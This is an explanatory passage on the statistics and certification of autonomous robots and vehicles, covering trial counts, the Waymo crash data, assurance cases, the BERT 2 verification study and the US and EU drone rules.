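Phoenix completed all its missions in the water, but what such a record proves depends on the number of missions. Suppose a robot has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial. Its chance of succeeding in one trial is 1 − *p*, and its chance of succeeding in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence choose *n* so that a robot with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

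(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this gives 298.07, so testers need 299 trials. For 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. The number of trials needed is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate. Ten successful missions rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

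If the robot fails once, the testers have to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a robot that passed is good enough. That probability also depends on how good the robot was likely to be before the test.

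A test that permits no failures will reject many good robots. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. If the testers plan 473 trials and permit one failure, this robot's chance of rejection falls to 8%. But they have to choose the plan in advance. If they start with 299 trials and extend the test to 473 only because the robot has failed once, a robot with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has about a 7.6% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

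### When the formula holds

The formula applies only if the trials are independent. Suppose the robot meets 30 boats a day for ten days, and its sonar works badly whenever a layer of warm water lies near the surface. If that layer is absent on all ten days, the robot may pass all 300 encounters. But for this fault, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, and ten trials could miss a condition that occurs on a quarter of all days.

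The trials must also represent the conditions in which the robot will work. If a tenth of its missions will take place in rough seas but all 299 trials take place in calm water, the trials provide no upper bound on its failure rate in rough seas. A robot that always failed in rough seas could pass all 299 trials and still fail in at least a tenth of its missions.

Finally, the software has to stay the same throughout the trials. If engineers repair a fault after trial 150, the first 150 results come from a different version of the software, so strictly the count starts again. How much of the old evidence an approving body can keep after a change is a separate problem.

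### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

In a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

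This is the smallest possible figure, because it requires a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were 20% safer than people. They used

*n* = λ₁ [(z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the lower rate assumed for the cars. Setting z₁ = 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and setting z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The test then requires about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 518 years. Detecting a 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles.

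At the time, Google had test-driven its cars for about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. They added that the human death rate also changes, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Less serious events are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse.

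Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, made this argument in aerospace almost a quarter of a century before RAND did. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND study mentions neither pair. Aircraft would need even more testing. Showing that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years on one machine.

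*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The error is small for the 11-billion-mile figure, since cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would still kill about 99 people over that distance, but it is large if the cars are much safer. For an 80% improvement, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed with no deaths at all. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths permitted. The mileage that seemed impossible in 2016 was so high partly because it assumed a small improvement.

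### Waymo's record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now has a fleet large enough to produce this kind of evidence. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas, according to Waymo's safety data. Waymo (2026) estimated in its September update that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes.

Waymo gets such figures by comparing the crashes it must report to the federal government with police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It adjusts the human crash rates to reflect the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported. It counts injuries to anyone involved, regardless of who was at fault.

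The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

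The published percentages make it possible to work out how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distances. The intervals below treat the human rate as known and allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
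| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Crash likely to be reported to police (IIHS) | 200 | 64 | 68% | 59% to 75% |

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure, even though the researchers processed the reports differently. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo itself counted 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

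Critics have focused on data quality. The journalist Hawkins reported that some safety advocates called Waymo's data incomplete when the company had driven 170 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, stresses that crash data is much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. IIHS agrees that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does, so nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors.

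These weaknesses could change the size of the reduction but probably not its direction. Without Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes, its reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. If the IIHS researchers had wrongly excluded 32 crashes, equal to half the number they counted, their reduction would be 52%. The difference in injury crashes would disappear only if the human rate were overstated by a factor of more than five.

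Another objection is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. Empty cars probably explain some of the fall in injuries but cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments.

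Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. The company does not test deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths and a single unchanged system, whereas Waymo's total combines miles driven by many software versions. The record also does not cover snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates. For a robot that works out of contact, the most important difference is that a Waymo car can ask a remote employee for help in an unusual situation, while the search robot cannot.

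### Staging the dangerous cases

Most miles in an ordinary road test are uneventful. Kalra and Paddock suggested accelerated testing as one way to supplement road tests. In one form, testers stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur in service. To correct for the difference, they weight each result by the situation's share of real encounters divided by its share of the tests.

Suppose 1% of the vessels that the search robot meets are small unlit boats at night. Testers stage 500 encounters with such boats and 500 ordinary ones. The robot fails in 50 of the first group and none of the second:

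| Encounter | Share in service | Share in tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit boat at night | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
| Ordinary vessel | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted failure rate is one in 1,000 encounters. In ordinary testing, the robot would meet an unlit boat only once in every 100 encounters, so it would need about 50,000 encounters to produce the same 50 failures. Engineers can also study the failures from the staged trials.

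However, 500 ordinary encounters without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.6%. Ordinary vessels are so common that a failure rate just below that limit would add almost six failures per 1,000 encounters, far more than the unlit boats do. To show that a robot is safe, testers who oversample dangerous cases therefore also need strong evidence about ordinary ones, which they may be able to get from simulation or long supervised use.

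The estimate also depends on the assumption that 1% of vessels are unlit boats, which staged trials cannot check. If the share in a strait is 3%, the estimated failure rate there is three times as high. The testers need a survey of the traffic, and one that relies on lights or radio transponders would miss the unlit boats.

### Adding earlier evidence

The sample-size formula leaves out anything already known about a new robot. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what people believe about the failure rate before the trials, and then update it with the results.

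A beta distribution is a convenient prior. It has two numbers, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1 if every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before testing. Each failure adds one to *a*, and each success adds one to *b*. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 1 in 100 is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. This falls below 5% after 298 trials, one fewer than the earlier formula requires. Testers who accept the prior can then say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

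Suppose the team has also run 1,990 successful simulations and tested a similar older robot. It decides that this evidence counts as much as 199 successful field trials, so it starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 200. It then needs only 99 field trials without a failure, because 200 + 99 = 299. If each field trial takes a day of ship time, the team saves more than six months.

Earlier evidence justifies running fewer field trials only if it is as reliable as the prior assumes. Suppose the simulator produced sonar echoes that were too clean, and the robot really fails in 2% of trials, twice the acceptable rate. It has a 13.5% chance of getting through 99 trials without a failure, compared with 0.24% for 298 trials. Relying on the wrong prior to reduce the number of trials therefore makes it more than 50 times as likely that this robot will be accepted.

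A strong prior can also hide evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the robot fails twice in its first 20 field trials. The trials alone give an estimated failure rate of 10%, but combining them with the prior lowers the estimate to 1.4%. If the prior had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 20 trials would have been below 1%. Rather than blame bad luck, the team should conclude that its earlier evidence was misleading.

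An approving body can guard against this by asking the team to repeat the calculation with less credit for earlier evidence, and with none. If the robot passes only with the most generous credit, the approval depends mainly on simulator results. The approving body should also require the team to fix the credit before the field trials begin.

### Rare dilemmas and opponents who learn

Suppose the search robot comes across a life raft once in 10,000 missions. Testers who run 2,995 missions have about a 74% chance of never encountering one, so a robot that abandoned every raft could easily pass. Few people would accept such a robot, even though its failure rate from this cause would be only 1 in 10,000 missions, well within a limit of 1 in 1,000.

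For such cases, testers have to stage rafts and measure how often the robot responds properly to them, rather than average its performance over all missions. If the robot succeeds in all of 59 trials, they can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 20 for the kinds of raft they have staged. The trials should include rafts that are half submerged, empty or full of people who do not wave.

The formula fails against adversaries for a different reason, because their choices depend on what the robot did before. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible decoy signals makes an armed robot attack the wrong ship. If testers choose signals at random, the robot has about a 74% chance of passing all 299 trials. An enemy who keeps trying different signals may eventually find the one that works and then use it every time. The failure rate would then rise from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1, although the robot has not changed.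 The same signal may also deceive every other robot that runs the same software.

For this reason, testers should also measure how much effort it takes to defeat the robot. They can hire several teams to play the enemy, give them access to the robot and its past results, and record how long each takes to make it break a limit. If one team succeeds in two days, the robot is not ready, however many random trials it has passed. If five teams each fail after a month, opponents with similar skill and resources would probably need longer. The navy can't calculate a failure rate from that, so it should also limit the harm a deceived robot could do, for example by not arming it.

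### Dividing the effort

For each way the robot might fail, testers can check whether the simulator includes the cause and whether matched trials have shown that it is represented accurately enough. If both are true, they should explore the combinations in simulation and repeat only a sample in the field. Otherwise, the main evidence has to come from field tests.

A team that can afford 400 field trials might use them as follows:

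1. Run 50 varied trials early, to discover what the simulator leaves out. Nobody should count these towards a pass.
2. Improve the simulator and run thousands of scenarios, repairing the robot until new kinds of failure become rare.
3. Run another 50 trials that match simulated ones, mostly cases in which the robot only just passed or failed. Easy cases would agree even if the simulator were poor.
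4. Freeze the software and run 299 trials in conditions that represent the intended missions, with no failures permitted. One trial remains in reserve for a run spoiled by something unrelated to the robot, such as a broken tracking receiver.

Staged dilemmas and hired opponents need a separate budget, because their results should not be averaged with those of the other trials. If the robot fails in the final stage, the team must repair it and repeat all 299 trials, so the team should not begin that stage while simulation is still revealing new faults every week. A team that can run only 59 final trials can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 20, but not one above 1 in 100. It should ask for approval only for missions in which one failure in 20 would be tolerable, such as mapping an empty stretch of seabed with a robot that the owner is willing to lose.

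## What turns test results into a certificate?

Even if the search robot has passed all 299 of its final field trials, the approving authority cannot tell from the results alone whether it may search a busy strait. The authority also needs to know which limit the trials tested, in what traffic and weather, with which version of the software, and why the robot can be expected to behave the same way on the mission. More passes would not answer these questions. For example, a developer might run 10,000 simulations of how the robot turns away from ships without simulating whether its sonar can detect them.

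Engineers connect test results to a decision with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. Safety engineers already write such cases for aircraft and other critical systems, and outside bodies often use them when deciding whether to approve a system, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The writer of a case states a claim, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and lists the conditions and assumptions the argument depends on.

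### An argument for one claim

In the claim "the vehicle keeps 1,000 m from surface contacts while out of contact", a naval officer would read "surface contact" as a vessel that the sensors have detected, so a robot that passed 300 metres from a fishing boat it never detected would satisfy the claim. "Keeps" also implies success every time, which no number of trials can show. A better version is "While it has no link to its operator, the robot stays at least 1,000 metres from every surface vessel in at least 99% of encounters."

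The claim then needs a context, because it cannot be true everywhere. If a ship is heading straight for the robot, the robot can get 1,000 metres clear only if it starts to move away when the ship is at least this many metres off:

1,000 × (ship's speed / robot's speed)

For a robot travelling at 3 knots and a ship at 12 knots, the distance is 4,000 metres. A robot that detects the ship at 5,000 metres therefore has a little over two minutes to recognise it and turn, even if it is heading towards the ship. If the ship travels at 15 knots, the robot has no time. The team should limit the claim to waters where ships do not exceed 12 knots, which rules out many busy straits regardless of the trial results. It should also specify the sea states, the sonar and the software version in the context.

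Within that context, four smaller claims support the main one:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects every vessel by the time it is 5,000 m away | Sonar trials with boats whose positions testers know | Every boat in the trials had its engine running |
| It then gets clear in time | A simulation campaign, with matched sea trials to measure the simulator's error | Ships in the area often change course |
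| If it abandons a task to get clear, its next task does not lead it back towards the vessel | A computer check of the 15 transitions, and simulations of each route | The vessel is drifting along the route to area C |
| It does all this without help | Field trials with the link switched off | The crew of the support boat warned other vessels away |

Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters, and looking for them is the most useful part of the work. If every boat in the trials had its engine running, a thousand more trials of the same kind would not help, so the team has to test with silent boats or exclude waters where boats drift.

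If four parts each fail in 1% of encounters, the robot may fail in as many as 4%, so showing that each part works 99% of the time is also not enough. To keep the total to 1%, the team could allow 0.7% for missed detections and 0.1% for each of the other parts. But ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, so most of the evidence for those parts will have to come from simulation or proof. The 299 field trials test the main claim directly, so they are a check on the whole argument.

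The case also assumes, for example, that the traffic survey is accurate and that nobody chases the robot. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous environments, recommends that developers make each requirement traceable through the design to the finished system. A reviewer can then start from the "1,000 metres" requirement and find the code that enforces it and the tests of that code.

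### Proof, simulation and experiment

Evidence is stronger when methods with different weaknesses lead to the same answer. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) proposed checking the same requirement with formal proof, simulation and physical experiment. If the results disagree, engineers look for the mistake in a model, a requirement or a tool, correct it and try again.

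The team tried this on BERT 2, a robot with a human-like upper body that passes parts to a person assembling a table. BERT 2 should let go of a part only if the person is looking at it, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The team required 95% of handovers to succeed for factory use and 60% for research.

| Evidence, in order | Handovers that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Formal model with guessed sensor errors | Almost 100% |
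| 100 simulations | 80% |
| 100 handovers to ten volunteers | 88% |
| 500 simulations after adjustment | 87.8% |
| Formal model after correction | 88.0% |

The first formal model left out the possibility that BERT 2 might drop the object. In the first simulations it did so in 20% of runs, partly because the simulator contained placeholder values for weights and materials. The real robot dropped the object in only 3 of 100 lifts. The formal model also let the robot keep reading its sensors until they all agreed or 100 seconds had passed, so one wrong reading hardly mattered. But the team had measured how often a sensor spoiled a whole handover. The corrected model in effect multiplies the success rates of the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the motion-planning software:

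0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The last factor comes from a single simulated run in which the control program crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner. A fault that occurs once in 500 runs has only an 18% chance of appearing in 100 handovers, so the volunteers would probably not have encountered it.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team put the failure rates from the volunteers' handovers into the formal model, and adjusted the simulated pulling force by trial and error until the simulator roughly matched those rates. All three figures therefore depend largely on the same 100 handovers. Webster and colleagues give the average as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 94%. Their conclusion still holds, since even 94% is too low for the factory. Predicting the results for new volunteers before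 testing them would have been a stricter check.

Agreement on one requirement also does not carry over to another. BERT 2 must not let go if the person is not ready, which matters more for safety than the success rate, but the team applied the full approach only to the success rate. No experiment tested the release requirement, because every volunteer was ready. The simulator's checks counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it. The formal model assumed that people were always ready and that the sensors never misreported readiness, so it could only give a probability of 1. A reviewer who saw passes from simulation and proof might wrongly believe that someone had shown what BERT 2 does when a person looks away.

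The 2021 white paper recommends this corroborative approach and advises developers to use the strongest methods on the most critical components. For the search robot, that could mean proof for the choice of the next goal, simulation for steering and sea trials for the sonar.

### Different evidence for different decisions

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, sort a robot's decisions into three layers, because a method that suits one may be useless for another:

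| Layer | In an aircraft | In the search robot | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Holding a depth, turning away from a ship | Proofs that the controls are stable, testing, software that monitors limits during operation |
| Rules | Rules of the air | The 1,000-metre limit, closed areas | Model checking, automatic analysis of the code, testing |
| Principles | Airmanship | Breaking a limit to help a life raft | Model checking of the robot's explicit reasoning |

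The principles layer takes over when no rule fits or when following one would do harm. For example, a failing drone should enter a forbidden but empty area rather than crash among people. If the robot has no explicit reasoning to check, Fisher and colleagues suggest testing it with ethically difficult scenarios. They knew of no proposals for testing this layer, however. The Naval Postgraduate School group mostly avoids the problem by having people settle such questions before launch.

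Fisher and colleagues start from how an authority licenses people to work out what it should require of software doing the same job. The authority can assess a pilot's physical skills in a simulator, and it can assess software in much the same way. A written exam would not work for software, because a program can store every answer without being able to apply any of them, so testers have to stage situations that require the knowledge. The authority must also list what it takes for granted in people. For example, a pilot would notice if a wing came off, but software will not allow for this unless somebody has designed it to.

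Fisher and colleagues add that requirements should state how much work the system has to do. An air traffic control program could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft. Similarly, the search robot could keep 1,000 metres from every vessel by staying in harbour, so its assurance case needs a second claim, about how much seabed it searches. The framework was a proposal in 2020. Fisher and colleagues illustrated it with examples ranging from vacuum cleaners to driverless trains, and acknowledged that such systems were unlikely to be certified at the time.

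### Qualifying a robot like a sailor

The Naval Postgraduate School's four qualification levels also start from the licensing of people. The last column suggests what a test would have to add at each level:

| Level | What the robot may do | Example | What a test should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Use lifesaving force in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard | Standing off at once when ordered |
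| 2. Intermediate | Use lifesaving force far from the commander | Search and rescue | Acting correctly after the link fails |
| 3. Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods | Deterring pirates | Hours of restraint under provocation |
| 4. Operational standard | Do the same where an enemy is trying to deceive it | Protecting ships in harbour | Holding fire on a decoy unless a human confirms the target |

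Brutzman and colleagues want testers to fill in a robot's qualification card by connecting its real hardware and software to a virtual environment and running carefully designed scenarios there. Some tests should try to provoke the robot into breaking its constraints. Testers would keep every decision and result as a certification record for each version of the hardware and software, and people would then review the logs.

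A sailor's qualification card describes one person, but a robot's should have separate entries for the individual machine and its software version, which the navy can copy to fifty vehicles. NASA uses "qualification" differently. It qualifies a spacecraft design once, however many copies it builds.

The single ladder also mixes distance, duration, weapons and deception. An unarmed survey robot in waters where an enemy sends false signals needs the deception tests of level 4, but not that level's approval to use lethal force. A navy could solve this by recording each ability separately. The group developed the levels by working through its four example missions, not by qualifying real robots.

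### Readiness and trust on separate scales

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes two separate nine-level scales for spacecraft, one for readiness and one for trust. A working group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, devised them. Readiness covers the evidence that the system behaves correctly, how well operators can work with it, the realism of the tests and the state of the software. Trust begins with the designer, who must find the system's performance acceptable and understandable. A tester must agree at levels 3 and 4, and an operator must agree from level 5, first in simulation and later in real use. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

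When trust in a robot is high but its readiness is low, people are over-confident, and a single scale combining the two would hide this. An approving body should not accept operators' enthusiasm in place of missing tests, so only the readiness scale belongs in the argument that a robot is safe.

The group illustrated the levels with an imaginary spacecraft whose docking is controlled by a neural network. Before it approaches a real partner, it practises in orbit with one simulated by a computer on the ground. The search robot could similarly swim in an empty bay while avoiding simulated ships, which it would receive as sonar readings. This would test the real vehicle's movements without endangering anyone, but it would not test the sonar.

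Hobbs and colleagues offer the levels as a starting point for discussion, and the definitions need more work. At readiness level 6, the code must meet all the standards for flight software, but the software entry for level 7 is identical to the one for level 3 and requires only early prototypes.

NASA has, however, used the underlying idea of extending a system's authority step by step. In 2009 it sent the rover Opportunity a program called AEGIS, which chooses rocks for a rover to study. Opportunity had been on Mars for almost six years and had finished its main mission. Engineers let AEGIS carry out more of the steps as their confidence grew, and NASA has used it routinely on the rover Curiosity since 2016.

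### Adding fairness and consent

A safety case can succeed even if the robot puts some people at much greater risk than others. Suppose the search robot breaks its 1,000-metre limit in 0.5% of encounters with steel ships and 8% of encounters with wooden boats, which make up one vessel in twenty. Its overall rate is 0.875% (0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8%), so it meets the 99% claim, but the crews of wooden boats face sixteen times the risk per encounter that the crews of steel ships do.

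The 2022 paper on ethics assurance sets out PRAISE, a template for arguing that a particular use of a system is ethically acceptable. It draws on four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. Transparency supports all four. In a case for the search robot, the 1,000-metre claim would come under non-maleficence. The navy would also have to argue that the survey is worth the risk. It would have to explain whether local fishing crews knew about the survey and could object (autonomy), and why the owners of wooden boats should bear more of the danger (justice). Transparency would require records that let investigators work out what happened and who approved it, because nobody can hold the right person accountable without them.

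The template's example, a robo-taxi service in a city centre, is hypothetical. Anyone who applies the template to a real robot will find few agreed measures. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, found that the standards for fairness, adaptability and cooperation still needed attention. They suggest that expert groups representing the system's stakeholders should decide which qualities matter most where standards are missing.

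The 2021 white paper more modestly recommends that developers list ethical hazards alongside safety hazards from the start. It refers them to BS 8611, a British standard that describes many such hazards. This is probably the easier place to begin, because a team that notices the problem with wooden boats early can still choose a better sonar.

### Do uncrewed boats face a higher bar?

In October 2023 Britain's Naval Authority Technical Group certified a small Royal Navy boat, APAC, to operate by remote control with nobody aboard. APAC is a standard Pacific 24 boat with added equipment for autonomy, and its certificate covers only experiments in set areas. Baker and Balfour, in *Certifying for Operate Safely* (2024), ask whether authorities hold autonomous vessels to higher standards than crewed ones because they distrust autonomous vessels. They point out that a Type 23 frigate may carry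 more than 120 people at over 20 knots in very rough seas with far fewer restrictions, though a crewed Pacific 24 would be a fairer comparison.

The APAC team had fixed success criteria for its own trials, but the officials who watched a demonstration had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe. A certificate from Lloyd's Register, a private body that certifies ships, mainly covers basic functions such as starting and stopping on command. It does not cover stopping distance, so naval certifiers tend to give it little weight. APAC was designed to run without a crew, but when it ran with people aboard, procedures required one person to press the emergency stop and a second in case the first fell overboard, which exposed both to danger.

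For a crewed ship, the authority certifies the vessel, while the navy trains and examines the crew. An autonomous vessel needs more evidence because it must also be shown to do the crew's job safely. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (2024), therefore propose a new category, "safe to operate itself safely", for highly autonomous systems. A system would first receive interim accreditation, which the authority could withdraw at any time, and would earn full accreditation through long and reliable service. Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never qualify, and want navies to ask first whether a task needs autonomy at all. They were still testing the scheme in interviews when they wrote the paper.

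Crewed ships also benefit from rules based on centuries of accidents, and uncrewed ships have no such record. An examiner who watches a new captain handle three emergencies can reasonably expect sensible behaviour in a fourth, but software may fail completely in a situation that looks only slightly different. If fifty boats run the same faulty program, they may all make the same mistake.

These arguments justify asking for more evidence that a robot meets a standard, but they do not by themselves justify a stricter standard. An authority could find out which it is demanding by putting experienced crews through the same encounters as the robot. If the crews keep 1,000 metres away in 97 encounters out of 100, requiring 99 from the robot is a stricter standard. The authority might still want it because the fishermen nearby never agreed to take part, but it should say that the standard is stricter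 and explain why.

Taking the crew off a boat removes some of the risk, and Baker and Balfour reasonably suggest accepting more danger to experimental boats in controlled areas. They want minimum benchmarks that depend on a vessel's size and purpose, with room for engineering judgement. Benchmarks would help both sides, since developers would know what to build and officials could no longer keep asking for more.

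### Who should judge the case

The developer should write the assurance case, since they usually know the robot best. But they also gain from approval, and may have chosen the tests and decided which failures to attribute to a broken receiver. Fisher and colleagues define certification as the work of an independent body, so the developer's assurance case is only an application for certification.

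Independence is hard to arrange in defence. In Britain, one authority argues that a vessel is safe to operate and the Naval Authority certifies it, but both belong to the ministry that wants the vessel. Spayne and colleagues describe how duty holders, the senior officers and officials responsible for particular risks, may also accept departures from the rules for military gain. When a duty holder overrides the certificate in this way, the record needs to show who did so and why.

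Interests also affect proposals for certification. The arms manufacturer Raytheon funded the report that recommended qualification cards, and one of the report's three authors worked there. Balfour works for NavyX, the Royal Navy unit that sought APAC's certificate. Their arguments may still be right, but people who want a robot approved should not set the pass mark alone.

Mistakes can also go unnoticed when nobody has anything to gain from them. In the text of the BERT 2 study, the robot broke its limit on starting speed in 78 of 98 tests, but the accompanying table lists 78 passes and 20 failures. Webster and colleagues published their recordings, so anyone can check which count is right. A certifier should insist on the same access to raw logs, because a summary may contain an error that favours approval.

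For the search robot, the developer could write the case and run most of the tests. The authority would fix the claim, the context and the pass criteria before the final trials. A separate team would then look for defeaters, run secret scenarios and supervise some of the 299 encounters at sea. Its fee would not depend on the result. The operator would confirm that the mission was within the approved context.

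The hardest part may be finding people for the separate team. Baker and Balfour note that the naval architects and engineers who usually handle certification know little about cyber security, and Spayne and colleagues make a similar point about training data. Many people with these skills work for developers. An authority could borrow experts from companies with no stake in the robot, or charge every applicant a fee to pay for permanent reviewers, whom applicants could not choose.

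## What must civil robots prove before they leave their operator's sight?

Civil authorities decide what evidence a robot's maker or operator must supply, check it, and limit what the robot may do. They rarely carry out most of the tests themselves. The evidence required for a drone depends mainly on whom it could hit. The maker of a driverless car must defend a full safety case. Maritime law assumes that a ship has a crew to exercise judgement, so the owner of an uncrewed ship must show that a machine can replace that crew. Authorities also want to know what a person can do remotely, and what the robot will do when it loses contact with that person.

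### Drones in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still approves flights beyond the operator's sight mainly through individual waivers and exemptions. In August 2025 it published a proposed set of rules, Part 108, that would make such flights routine. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the text four days before that deadline. The details below therefore come from the proposal.

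A manufacturer would declare that its drone meets technical standards accepted by the FAA, and the agency would decide whether to accept the declaration. The operator would then need a permit or a certificate. A delivery company with a permit could fly up to 100 drones at once, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and would be overseen more closely.

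An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would watch these drones and intervene when necessary. Nobody would steer the drones with a joystick, and neither role would require a pilot's licence. If the command link failed, the drone would have to carry out a planned response by itself.

The main dispute is over who gives way. The proposal would, under certain conditions, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots can hardly yield to a small drone they cannot see, so in practice the rule would push them to buy transmitters. The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later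 found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### One flight under the European method

In the European Union, the operator of a medium-risk drone applies for authorisation from the aviation authority of the country where the operator is registered. The operator usually supports the application with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method devised by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The figures here come from SORA version 2.5.

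Suppose a company wants to inspect a power line with a drone that measures 2 metres across and can fly at 30 metres per second. It will fly 100 metres up, over countryside with at most 200 people per square kilometre. The company first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the number of people below:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
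|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The flight starts in class 5. Each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the one below it. If the company has evidence that a parachute would make a crash much less harmful, it may lower the flight to class 4.

It then finds the air risk class, from *a*, where other aircraft are very unlikely, to *d*. Low flights over the countryside in uncontrolled airspace are normally in class *b*, and similar flights over a town are in class *c*. Together the two classes give an assurance level from I to VI:

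| Final ground risk | Air risk *a* | Air risk *b* | Air risk *c* | Air risk *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The inspection flight is at level III with the parachute and level IV without it. The level sets how strong the evidence must be for 17 safety objectives, on matters such as the drone's design, its radio link and crew training. At low assurance, the applicant only has to declare that it meets an objective. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence such as test results, and high assurance requires a competent third party to check the claim. For the radio link, level III requires low assurance and level IV requires medium. At level IV, the EU's aviation safety agency also has to verify the drone's design, whereas at level III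 the national authority can usually rely on the manufacturer's declaration.

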